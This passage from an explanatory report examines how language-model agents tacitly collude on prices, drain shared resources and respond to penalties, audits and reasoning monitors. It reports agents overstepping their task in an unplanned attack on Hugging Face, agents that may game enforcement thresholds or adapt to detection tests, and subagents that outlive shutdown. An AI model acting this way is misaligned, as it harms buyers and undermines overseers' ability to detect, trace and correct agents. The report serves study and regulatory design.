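| One language model, one Q-learning program | 1.58 | 8% | 8% |
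| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Differences in patience and data cut the price increase by more than half. A difference in model size had almost no effect, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one learned to follow it. A Q-learning program changed its price too erratically for the language model to coordinate with it, and their prices never settled.

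Keppo and colleagues understate how much larger groups of sellers overcharged, because they compare every price with 1.47 even though the competitive price falls as sellers join the market. Lee, who uses the same demand formula, gives a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers. The formula gives about 1.37 for three and 1.31 for five, and the last column of the table uses these figures. Five sellers still charged 15 per cent more than the competitive price, although they never settled on a common price. Three sellers charged 2.00, which is what a single owner of all three would have charged.

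High prices were also more robust with a different model. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the main tests with GPT-5-mini, prices were 57 per cent above the competitive level with two patient agents, 36 per cent with one patient and one short-sighted agent, and 42 per cent with unequal data. Each test had only five runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Differences in patience and data still lowered prices, but buyers paid far more than they would have in a competitive market.

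Lee tested whether rivals who buy their agents from different companies find it hard to coordinate. The experiment used four sellers and the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with their reasoning turned down as far as each company allowed. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times, for 200 periods per run. The results below show how much of the extra profit available to a monopolist the sellers captured.

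| Models in the market | Share of the extra monopoly profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT agents made less than competitive profits because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Overall, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than those with a single model. The market with one of each model was close to competitive, but its difference from the single-model average was no longer statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. Mixing Gemini with Claude was worse for buyers than Claude alone, and more profitable for sellers than either model alone. A regulator who simply required competing shops to use different AI suppliers might therefore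 achieve nothing, or do harm.

### What real markets look like

Nobody has measured how similar the pricing agents in real markets are. Keppo and colleagues say that firms started using language models for pricing too recently for much public data to exist. Delta, the US airline, announced in 2025 that it was using generative AI to set some domestic fares, but an announcement like that doesn't disclose the system's objective or what information it has about competitors.

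Data access probably varies a lot between industries. Market-research companies such as NielsenIQ sell detailed price data to premium clients and coarser figures to others, which puts some sellers at a disadvantage. Petrol stations, by contrast, display their prices publicly. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose pricing software for landlords used non-public information from competitors. A shared service like this removes the difference in data that kept prices down in the experiment.

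Sellers are also likely to differ in patience. A shop that may run out of cash next month has little reason to protect next year's prices, whereas a large chain can wait. The number of sellers ranges from two petrol stations on a country road to dozens of merchants offering the same product online. Suppliers build their pricing tools on different models, but Lee's results give little reason to rely on those differences.

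On this evidence, the greatest risk is in small markets where a few well-established sellers can see one another's prices. Differences between sellers may also shrink over time. A merger can give two firms the same objective, and firms have reason to make their agents more alike if they know that differences lower their profits. Keppo and colleagues ask whether firms will do this deliberately, but they can't tell from their experiments, because they chose the agents themselves.

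### Draining a shared reserve

Experiments with shared resources test whether agents fail their own principals. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues started this line of work with language models by releasing GovSim, which gives groups of agents a renewable resource to share. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) report in *Draining the Energy Commons* that most groups failed to preserve the resource. In their own experiment, they look for the point where the failure begins.

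Four agents each run a household that generates electricity by day and needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night. Each household has 7.25 kWh left over from the day, so together the four need another 11 kWh from a shared reserve. The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts with 30. It replenishes fastest when half full and not at all when empty. An agent can draw on the reserve, contribute to it, or switch off some of its household's appliances. If the reserve runs out, the households have to use costly power from the grid.

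Each agent's instructions were to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce what was available later, but no request to cooperate. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken.

In the hardest condition, the reserve gained at most 9.17 kWh per round, 1.83 less than the households needed. Ignoring wear on the reserve, the agents could have closed this gap if each had cut its household's nightly use by about 0.46 kWh, less than 5 per cent. Waiting made the problem worse, because with 10 kWh left in the reserve, replenishment falls to about 5.1 kWh and the gap grows to 5.9.

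Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran this ten times for each of three models, with four copies of the same model in every run. When the reserve could replenish at least as fast as the households used it, the agents preserved it almost perfectly. The table shows how far the reserve fell below its most productive level, on average, when it could only replenish more slowly than they used it.

| Model | Need 10% above fastest replenishment | Need 20% above | Need 20% above, more reasoning |
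|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2% | 39.4% | 46.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 24.1% | 45.5% | 10.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 35.5% | 57.6% | 58.1% |

In 29 of the 30 runs in the hardest condition without extra reasoning, the agents effectively emptied the reserve before the 24 rounds ended. They needed more than 90 per cent of their grid power in the second half, so the households that had been comfortable early on were worse off later.

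This resembles the database problem, except that on the database, restraint in a single round never benefits the agent, however clever it is. In the energy experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested households would have preserved the reserve if they gave each round 95 per cent of the weight of the one before. At 90 per cent, they would have drained it much as the language models did. The agents had instructions to keep the supply going throughout, so by this calculation they served their own households badly. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, their individual capability was below 1.

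The calculation is approximate, since it considers only households that follow the same simple policy in every round and depends on how the researchers weighed grid power against switching off appliances. But it suggests that better planning could solve some shared-resource problems without any new rule. More reasoning helped Gemini a great deal but didn't help GPT or Grok. Communication might also help, since these agents had no way to agree on a limit or notice who was exceeding it.

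### Whether the agents were well behaved to begin with

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that individually aligned systems can form a group that isn't aligned. He points out that if developers need a separate test for the group, a good result for each agent doesn't guarantee a good result for all of them together. The same problem arises when the group deals with people and institutions.

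Großmann is right as a matter of logic, and the database is enough to prove it. His experimental evidence is weaker. In one of the four studies he cites, Shen and colleagues compared single agents with organisations of agents, all built from models trained to follow the ethical principles of Anthropic's Claude. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but did worse on ethics. In another, by De Marzo and colleagues, a tendency to conform drove populations of agents towards the opposite of the opinion each had started with. Großmann acknowledges that none of the four studies establishes that its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so a flaw in each agent too small to notice in isolation could explain a bad result in the group.

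The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 has the same weakness as evidence, to a greater degree. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in the attack, which nobody had planned. Großmann reports that some recognised it as outside their task and continued, and that one of them noted that its peers were doing it. Behaviour can evidently spread through a group in ways that a test of a single agent would miss. But all of these agents belonged to one developer, which hadn't authorised the attack, and METR called it a "misalignment incident". It was a large-scale failure of direct alignment, so it is weak evidence of what happens when agents serve different principals faithfully.

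Großmann's caveat matters much less for pricing. A petrol station owner who tells an agent to maximise profit gets what he asked for when the agent keeps prices high, so no hidden flaw is needed to explain the result. He might object if the agent exposed him to legal trouble, but whether tacit collusion does so is a separate question. Drivers pay the high prices even if the agent had no bad intentions.

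Even so, some of the high prices in these experiments came from agents that served their sellers badly. Lee's GPT agents set prices too high even for their sellers' own good, as did four of the 20 groups of Gemini agents, which stayed at their opening price of 3.00. Other agents may have missed chances to earn more. In Lee's market, a seller that cut its price from the monopoly level of 2.05 to 1.50 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round if its three rivals didn't react. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude agents lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. A rival that noticed this could often have undercut them without their cutting prices in response, though a cut to 1.50 might have provoked a stronger response than the small cuts Lee mostly observed.

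Better agents might find such opportunities and start competing, which would help buyers. Or they might learn to retaliate more reliably, which would remove the opportunities and keep prices high. Keppo and colleagues' comparison of two models gives some reason to expect high prices. Two patient copies of GPT-5-mini, which they describe as the more capable model, charged an average of 2.31, compared with 1.80 for DeepSeek-R1. But 2.31 is well above the monopoly price of 1.92, so the GPT-5-mini agents charged buyers more and still earned their sellers less profit than the monopoly price would have.

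## Whether penalties change what agents do

Agents can keep prices high without being told to. A rule against this is easy to add to an agent's instructions, but enforcing it requires someone to monitor the market and collect fines. Enforcement is worth the extra expense only if penalties work where instructions fail. A few experiments have compared the two.

### Two firms under three sets of rules

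Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, in the simulated market they used to test their governance graph. Two firms, each run by a language model, can both make goods A and B. It is a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price of each good falls as total output rises. One firm makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other's costs are reversed. Both see past prices, quantities and profits, and keep notes from round to round, but they can't exchange messages. Their instructions are to maximise long-run profit.

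Lin and colleagues found that firms tended to divide this market, each leaving one good to its rival. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with a copy of itself and with each of the others. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each set of rules, for a total of 90 runs per set.

The first condition had no rules. In the second, the firms' instructions prohibited them from coordinating output, dividing the market or restricting production to raise prices. The text said that someone might be monitoring them but set no penalty. In the third, a program checked the market every round and could impose three sanctions in order of severity:

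- **Warning:** the firm receives a public notice and pays nothing.
- **Fine:** the firm loses 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, rising with repeated violations, and at least $200.
- **Suspension:** the firm must stop producing for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

A firm could also earn a credit for two clean rounds in a row and use it to lower its fine by one level. Every round, each firm received a notice with its own status, its rival's status, and advice to diversify across goods.

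The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The score depends on how much each firm specialises in one good and how much one firm dominates each good, compared with the Nash equilibrium of a single round.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
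| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the average score in all six combinations. If enforcement had no effect, all six averages would move in the same direction only about one time in 32. The written prohibition had no consistent effect. It lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 for paired Grok firms but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for paired GPT-5 Mini firms.

The program intervened often, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It imposed at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, and the first usually took effect around the fifth round. At least 34 of the 43 runs that ended with only a mild score had included a sanction. Either the program corrected firms that had started to divide the market, or it sanctioned some that were doing little wrong. In both cases, the threat of a penalty did not keep firms out of trouble from the start.

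The enforced rules differed from the prohibition in feedback as well as penalties. Firms under the prohibition read the same text every round, while firms under enforcement learned from notices how they were doing and what to change. To separate the effect of the fines from that of the feedback, researchers would need a fourth condition with the same notices but no fines.

### Did buyers pay less?

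The program checked for firms that changed output together or kept it suspiciously similar, and for specialisation and dominance, which the score also measures. The experiment therefore shows that firms moved away from a pattern that was costing them money, but not that buyers gained. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report the firms' profits but not the prices buyers paid. Combined profits were 16 per cent lower under enforcement than without rules, but the fines account for some of the difference.

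The score and the price can easily diverge. In the original version of this market, a good's price in dollars is 100 minus half the total output. The table uses that formula to compare four ways the two firms could behave.

| What each firm makes per round | Price of each good | Combined profit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 of its cheaper good, 26.7 of the other (Nash equilibrium) | $63.33 | $2,889 | 0 |
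| 80 of its cheaper good, 5 of the other | $57.50 | $2,875 | 4 |
| 60 of its cheaper good, none of the other | $70.00 | $3,600 | 4 |
| 27.5 of each good | $72.50 | $3,025 | 0 |

The second row resembles what Lin and colleagues often observed. It counts as severe collusion, yet buyers pay less than in the Nash equilibrium, because the firms have divided the market without cutting output. In the last row, the firms cut output evenly and charge the highest price of the four, but the score is 0. The program might still have caught them for producing such similar quantities. The fall in severe collusion from 50 to 5.6 per cent could therefore have helped buyers a lot, a little or not at all.

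Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds. One of their thresholds allows a fined firm to get relief only if sales of a good are not too concentrated. It uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, which is 0.5 for two equal firms and 1 for a monopoly. The limit of 0.65 allows one firm to hold about 77 per cent of the sales of a good, compared with 64 per cent in the Nash equilibrium. Under enforcement the index averaged about 0.63, just below the limit. This may be a coincidence, since the sample notices don't mention the figure, but firms that found the limit by trial and error would reach a similar level of concentration.

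### A penalty the agents couldn't see

Garra repeated the work of Fish and colleagues in a market with two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers, then tested three interventions separately. The first was a warning in the prompt that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained high prices. The second subtracted a penalty from the sellers' profits without telling them. The third added another seller.

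These are the average prices over the last 50 of 300 periods, under the prompt that warned agents not to undermine profitability.

| Intervention | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| Additional seller | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0 of 7 |

Under the other prompt, which mentioned the benefits of undercutting, the average price without an intervention was 1.40, already below the competitive level. It was slightly higher with the warning (1.45) and the penalty (1.43), but with seven runs per condition, differences this small may be due to chance. The statistical tests compare the two prompts, not the interventions, so the penalty's apparent advantage over the warning is tentative. Garra calls the estimates exploratory.

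The more a seller overcharged, the larger its penalty. Each period, a program calculated a probability of detection from how suspicious recent prices looked. It multiplied this by a running total of the seller's overcharges, in which older ones gradually counted for less, and deducted the result from the seller's profit. If both sellers held the monopoly price of 1.92, for example, each would make about 33.7 per period before the penalty. The penalty would eventually take 16.3 of that and leave 17.4, less than the 22.3 each would make at the competitive price.

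Moderate overcharging was still profitable. By the same formula, two sellers that both charged about 1.65 would each keep 26.9, so a perfectly coordinated pair would have stayed well above the competitive price. The agents ended up lower, at 1.51, perhaps because high prices were harder to sustain once they brought in less, or because the agents never found the most profitable price.

The sellers didn't seem to realise they were being penalised. Garra searched their written plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they suspected a regulator. High prices brought them less money, as they would if customers had become more sensitive to price. This is good evidence that agents respond to what they earn, but weaker evidence for deterrence, which works through the threat of a penalty that may never come. The simulated sellers lost a little every period, whereas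 a real cartel might pay nothing for years and then receive a very large fine.

The additional seller had the largest effect, but it was an unusual competitor because it chose a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52 each period, regardless of what the others did. When Keppo and colleagues added a third patient language-model agent to a market of two, prices went up. Adding a seller seems to help buyers if the newcomer doesn't coordinate with the others. An authority that encourages new firms to enter a market can't assume they won't coordinate, especially if they buy the same kind of pricing agent as existing sellers.

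### Fixed fines and damages

Garra based the penalty on a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a cartel chooses its prices over time and risks detection. Harrington found that a fixed fine doesn't change the price the cartel eventually settles on. Damages that grow with the overcharge lower that price, and they lower it further when detection is more likely or the law multiplies the damages.

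To see why in a simplified example, suppose the two petrol stations together earn an extra 20*x* − *x*² euros a day by charging *x* cents above the competitive price. They earn the most at 10 cents, where they make €100. Now suppose they face an expected fine of €40 a day for colluding, whatever price they choose. They still earn the most at 10 cents, now €60, so they don't change the price. If they instead expect to pay €8 a day in damages for each cent of overcharge, their extra profit is 12*x* − *x*², which is highest at 6 cents. Drivers then pay 4 cents less, although the stations are still colluding.

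An expected fine above €100 would end the collusion, because no overcharge could earn enough to cover it. A fixed fine therefore affects whether firms collude, while damages also affect how much they overcharge. A fixed fine was enough for the ten database users because each chose only between restraint and heavy use. The form of the penalty matters more for prices, which can vary by a cent at a time.

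The fines in the Cournot experiment were a share of profit. If a firm expects to lose 35 per cent of its profit whatever it does, the output that was most profitable before the fine is still the most profitable after it. Such a fine changes behaviour only if the firm can escape it, or move to a lower rate, by behaving differently, so the thresholds matter as much as the rates.

### Why instructions worked in one experiment

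A written prohibition did almost nothing on average in the Cournot experiment, and Garra's warning removed a little over half of the overcharge. An instruction had a larger effect in a third experiment, in which Keppo and colleagues told pricing agents based on GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, without saying how. The instruction cut the average price charged by two patient agents from 2.31 to 1.04, which was 29 per cent below the competitive price and barely above their cost of 1. When one agent could see its rival's prices and the other couldn't, the average fell from 2.09 to 1.44, close to the competitive level. Each condition had only five runs, but the changes are far larger than the variation between runs.

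The choice of model can't explain the whole conflict, because GPT-5 Mini is also the model that divided the market more when Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues prohibited market division. The experiments' designs offer better explanations.

An obvious way for an agent that sets a price to avoid collusion is to charge less. The right response is less clear for a firm that makes two goods at different costs, because even in the Nash equilibrium it makes nearly twice as much of the good that is cheaper to make as it does of the other. The prohibition barred the firm from specialising by leaving goods to its rival, but also required it to choose the quantities that would maximise its own profit. A firm could easily conclude that making mostly its cheaper good was ordinary competition.

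The studies also measured different things. Keppo and colleagues measured prices, whereas the collusion score is based on which firm makes which good. If firms in the Cournot experiment had responded to the prohibition by producing more of the good they could make more cheaply, buyers would have paid less for it and the score might have risen. The firms' combined profit was about 4 per cent lower under the prohibition than without rules, although nobody was collecting fines. That could reflect lower prices or chance.

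Finally, the wording differed. Keppo and colleagues gave their agents a direct instruction, while Garra warned the agents of a risk and let them decide whether to take it. An agent whose top priority is profit may treat a possible penalty as one more cost. All three studies are therefore consistent with the view that a language model may follow a direct instruction not to collude if it can tell what the instruction requires.

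A firm would still have little reason to give its agent such an instruction. Under the market's demand formula, two sellers that charge 1.04 earn only about a tenth of their competitive profit, and a seller could earn much more by deleting the instruction. Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that firms may lack the incentive to use it and that authorities may be unable to check whether they do. Firms would need a reason to keep even an instruction that works perfectly, and a legal penalty could provide one.

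### Agents that choose whether to face sanctions

In the pricing experiments, the researchers imposed the rules. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead let agents choose between a group with sanctions and one without. It adapted an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran with people in 2006.

Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into its group's common pot. The researchers multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally among the group's members. If all seven are in one group, a token in the pot returns about 0.23 tokens to the agent that put it there, so each agent does best by contributing nothing. But if everyone contributes everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

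In the group with sanctions, members can then use a separate allowance of 20 tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gives another member one token, and each token spent on a punishment takes away three. Including the allowance, each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperates fully and 40 if everyone free-rides.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
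|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | Almost 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The last two are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models generally cooperated less than the others. All of these models are now well out of date, so this difference may no longer hold.

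Agents running on o1-mini usually chose the group without sanctions and contributed little. One explained that the group had "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation", so the best strategy was to contribute nothing. An agent that reasons this way may well respond to penalties, but it will choose to avoid them if the rules are voluntary. A public authority, or a private owner who controls the only access to a resource, can remove that choice.

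Actual punishment was not the main reason the more cooperative models contributed. GPT-4o agents hardly punished anyone, and Llama agents gave far more rewards than punishments. The possibility of punishment may have been enough to make these agents contribute, or they may have been inclined to contribute anyway. Since every agent had access to a group with sanctions, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

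Punishment also creates its own collective action problem. Everyone benefits when somebody punishes a free-rider, but only the punisher pays for it, so each agent would rather leave it to others. Too much punishment can also be worse than none. In a single run with o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, agents contributed 12.6 tokens on average but ended up with only 37 each per round, compared with the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. A taxpayer-funded regulator would solve the first problem by sharing the cost of enforcement, but its penalties could still do more harm than good.

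### What simulated regulators don't face

Researchers simulated public policy with learning agents before they used language models. In *The AI Economist* (2022), Stephan Zheng and colleagues trained simulated workers to gather materials, trade and build houses, while a second learning program adjusted their income taxes. The program found tax schedules that balanced equality and productivity better than the standard ones the researchers compared them with. But the workers also learned to get around the tax rules by alternating between high and low incomes, which reduced their tax.

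The pricing and Cournot experiments gave agents much less room to evade or weaken the rules. A firm couldn't split itself in two, trade under another name or send its rival a hidden message. Firms also couldn't lobby for weaker rules, because the researchers had fixed the thresholds before the first round. In a real industry, firms would probably have argued that the 0.65 threshold was too strict.

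The simulated regulators also had better information than a real one could have. Garra's program used the exact competitive price, which the researcher had calculated from the demand formula. A real authority would have to estimate it. If it estimated 1.33 when the true figure was 1.47, it would treat sellers charging the competitive price as overcharging by 0.14 per unit.

An authority can also punish firms wrongly if it ignores their costs. Suppose that each firm's more expensive good in the Cournot market cost $70 to make instead of $50. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm would then stop making that good, leaving each good with a single producer. An authority that kept the limit of 0.65 would fine both firms for competing normally. The firms would need a way to appeal and present evidence of their costs, but the program in the experiment allowed no appeals.

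The program also checked both firms every round at no cost and always collected its fines. With the original costs, a firm that divides the market completely makes $1,800 a round, compared with $1,444 in the Nash equilibrium. If an authority takes all of the profit every round, the firm is better off not dividing the market. If the authority can afford to check only one round in ten and fines the firm a single round's profit when it does, dividing the market is still profitable, because the average fine of $180 a round is less than the $356 gain.

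## Whether a regulator can see what happened and who did it

An authority that checks only one round in ten can catch more violations by checking more often, but only if it understands what it finds. It has to notice a harmful pattern, tell it apart from innocent behaviour, and trace it to someone it can hold to account. The *p* in the deterrence formula is the product of its chances of success at each step. Suppose an authority notices half of all violations, correctly identifies four in five of those as violations, and can trace half of the ones it identifies. It then penalises one violation in five, and the fine for heavy use of the database must exceed 27.5. If it could trace every violation it identifies, the fine would only have to exceed 13.75.

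A regulator can easily count database queries but will find it harder to judge prices, because it may see that a price is high without knowing whether the seller's costs are high too.

### Auditing prices without reading the algorithm

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) argues that reading a pricing program's code takes expensive experts, may expose trade secrets and, if the program is a neural network, reveals little about how it will behave. A regulator could instead feed the program invented market data and watch what it charges, but could try only a tiny share of the possible situations. A seller could also hide collusive behaviour from the test, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

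Their alternative uses records that the program keeps while it is selling. For each price the program charged, the auditor calculates how much more the seller would have earned in those periods by charging a different price, with its rivals' prices unchanged. They call this calibrated regret. If regret is close to zero, the seller was charging roughly the best price for itself. Colluding sellers have high regret, because each gives up the immediate profit from undercutting the others. The calculation leaves out any later retaliation, and fear of retaliation keeps a collusive price high.

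In the simulated market with two sellers, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. If both sellers charge 1.92, each makes about 33.7 per period at its true cost of 1 per unit. A seller could have made 41.0 by charging 1.66 while its rival stayed at 1.92, so its regret is about 7.3 per period, more than a fifth of its profit.

The auditor may not know the seller's cost, however, and the result depends heavily on it.

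| Assumed cost per unit | Profit at 1.92 | Best price against a rival at 1.92 | Profit at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (the true cost) | 33.7 | 1.66 | 41.0 |
| 1.20 | 26.4 | 1.74 | 29.3 |
| 1.40 | 19.1 | 1.85 | 19.5 |
| 1.53 | 14.3 | 1.92 | 14.3 |

Hartline and colleagues would pass a seller if its regret is small for at least one plausible cost. This seller passes if the auditor accepts that its cost might be 1.53, but fails if the auditor knows from wholesale invoices that nobody pays more than 1.20. When a seller has changed its price, fewer costs can justify its behavior. If the two sellers had both charged 1.47 during a price war and 1.92 afterwards, no single cost would explain both prices. However, the method assumes that each seller's cost stays fixed, so real changes in cost would complicate the audit.

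The pricing program has to record the probability it gave each price in every period, the price it charged, and how much it sold. It must also try other prices occasionally, because an auditor can't tell from sales at 1.92 how much it would have sold at 1.66. If it charges 1.66 at random in one period out of twenty, the auditor can add up the profit from those periods and multiply by twenty to estimate what the program would have earned by charging 1.66 in every period. Estimates for rarely tried prices are imprecise, so the audit needs many periods. Hartline and colleagues describe a way for any good pricing program to collect these data with little loss of performance. A language model doesn't normally choose from a list of prices with known probabilities, so its operator would probably have to add the random variation.

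A pass shows only that the seller's prices are consistent with independent profit-seeking at some plausible cost. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that a seller can pass and still overcharge by acting as if its costs were higher, or by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. They suggest a stricter check for pricing tools on platforms such as Airbnb and eBay, where sellers enter their own costs. The auditor could test each seller's prices against the costs it reported. A seller could still report a false cost, but an investigator could compare the recorded figure with the seller's invoices.

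Failing the audit shows that the seller passed up profit, possibly because of collusion or a bad program. Lee's GPT agents, whose high prices drove customers away, would fail at any realistic seller cost. Hartline and colleagues see no loss in forbidding programs that fail, because good programs can pass. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) classes a requirement to pass the audit as a per se rule, which means an authority doesn't have to prove that the conduct harmed anyone.

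### What an agent's reasoning reveals

Unlike older pricing programs, language models can write out their reasoning before they choose a price, which provides another source of evidence. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether this reasoning reveals collusion. They ran nine models in the two-seller market and eight of them in a three-seller version, and compared the influences on price mentioned in each model's reasoning with those statistically detectable in its behaviour.

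Models with accurate reasoning were not reliably less collusive. In the two-seller market, GPT-5 had the most accurate reasoning of the nine models, yet its sellers captured 56 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopolist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored near the bottom for accuracy, and its sellers captured 98 per cent. Claude's reasoning still revealed its general approach, because it described cooperating with the other seller and its prices matched.

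An authority that looked for misleading reasoning would therefore have had little cause to investigate GPT-5. One that searched for cooperative language would have found Claude Sonnet 4.5 but missed Mistral 7B, whose sellers captured 18 per cent of the extra profit without any such language in their reasoning. Lee and Park conclude that authorities still need to audit prices. In their subtitle, they go further and claim that monitoring an agent's reasoning "cannot detect" collusion, but it could have detected collusion by the Claude models. Authorities can use written reasoning as evidence against a firm, but they shouldn't clear a firm just because its record looks innocent. The models date from 2025 or earlier and the number of runs was small, so the ranking of models matters less than this general point.

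### Why prices move together

Prices that rise together are an obvious warning sign, but they have several possible causes.

| Cause | Example | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared costs | Crude oil becomes more expensive for both petrol stations | The gap between price and cost stays about the same |
| Shared knowledge of demand | Hotels in a business district charge more on weekdays | Each hotel's price is close to its most profitable one for that day |
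| A shared model | Two shops' agents respond identically to the same news | Their prices stay similar even if neither agent can see the other's |
| Tacit collusion | Neither petrol station undercuts the other | Each gives up an immediate profit by keeping its price high |

Hartline and colleagues use the hotels as an example of why an audit must allow for correlated prices. A shared model is harder to deal with because it can produce both coincidence and collusion. If two shops ask the same model for a price, they may get the same answer without either responding to the other. But if the model tends to follow a rival's price increase, two copies can raise prices together. An authority could find out which is happening by rerunning the agents with the rival's price hidden or changed. Lee and Park suggest a similar test, but warn that it may fail against agents that recognise it and adapt.

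The harm from a screening test's mistakes depends on how rare collusion is. Suppose that 50 of a country's 1,000 local petrol markets are collusive, and that a test flags 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. It would flag 135 markets, 95 of them not collusive. A stricter test might flag only 2 per cent of the non-collusive markets but also only half of the collusive ones. It would flag 44 markets, 25 of them collusive, and miss the other 25 collusive markets.

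If a flag only starts an investigation, a false one wastes staff time and legal fees. If it triggers a penalty, a false one punishes honest firms for competing normally, and they may become reluctant to pass on higher costs or react to a rival's price. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an Australian government report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), includes an example in which a marketplace detects matching price rises and automatically suspends the sellers' agents. When wholesale prices rise, this could remove honest sellers and leave buyers with less choice. Matching price rises would be a better reason to examine the sellers' costs and run an audit than to suspend anyone.

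### One organisation or many

Once an authority has recognised a violation, it still has to find out who was behind it. Reid and colleagues, who wrote their report at Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, argue that the difficulty depends on what common rules bind the agents. They distinguish three situations:

- One organisation controls all the agents.
- Several organisations run their own agents under shared rules, as in an online marketplace.
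- Agents meet on the open internet, where no one is in charge.

If one company ran all ten agents on the database, it could give each an identifier, record every query, and order them all to hold back. If ten companies ran them, the database's owner could require identification as a condition of access, but no company could inspect another's agent. On the open internet, an agent's owner may be impossible to identify. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is an example of the first and easiest case, because all the agents were OpenAI's and OpenAI assisted the investigation.

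Reid and colleagues also distinguish which agent caused an outcome from who authorised it. Investigators may fail to identify the agent that caused the outcome because records are missing, because they can't find the decisive step in a complete record, or because there was no decisive step. The database slowdown has no decisive step because all ten users cause it together. A rule about conduct, such as a legal cap on each user's queries, avoids this problem because the authority only has to know who exceeded the cap.

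Four tools could help an authority trace agents, and each leaves something out.

| Tool | What it records | Who would hold it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which agent acted, and for whom | The issuer, such as an employer, platform or payment firm | Agents whose owners never obtained one |
| Registry | Which agents or models exist, and who answers for them | A marketplace, an industry body or a government | What the agents did |
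| Activity log | Actions, and messages between agents | Usually each firm, for its own agents | What happened at other firms |
| Pooled monitoring | Patterns across firms, such as matching price rises | A marketplace or another shared body | Firms outside the pool, and often the cause of a pattern |

### Copies and chains of agents

Software is easy to copy, so an identifier for a model or a company account isn't precise enough. If a hundred copies of an agent share one account, the log shows only that one of them acted. Reid and colleagues therefore want a separate identifier for each running copy, linked to a named person who is responsible for it. An agent may also launch others to do parts of its work, and these may keep running after somebody shuts the first one down. A time limit on every copy would eventually stop them.

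One owner can also pose as many people by running many agents. Security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly one for every 88. Linking every agent's identifier to its owner would expose a database user who splits his queries among several agents to stay under a cap, unless he could register under several names.

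A chain of agents is harder to follow when the agents belong to different firms. A shopper's agent might ask a travel company's agent to arrange a trip, and the travel company's agent might use a third firm's agent to book a hotel and a fourth firm's agent to pay. If each of the four firms has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a usable record, independently of the others, investigators can reconstruct the whole chain only about 66 per cent of the time.

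Reid and colleagues propose that the firms use a common system of identifiers and sign their records cryptographically, so that nobody can alter the records unnoticed. But a signature shows only that a firm stands by its record, not that the event took place. Even true records may not settle a dispute. In one of the report's examples, a buyer's agent orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March, and the supplier's agent reads the same data as 18 crates for 3 July. The firms' logs would match. To prevent such misreadings, the firms would have to agree in advance on what each field means.

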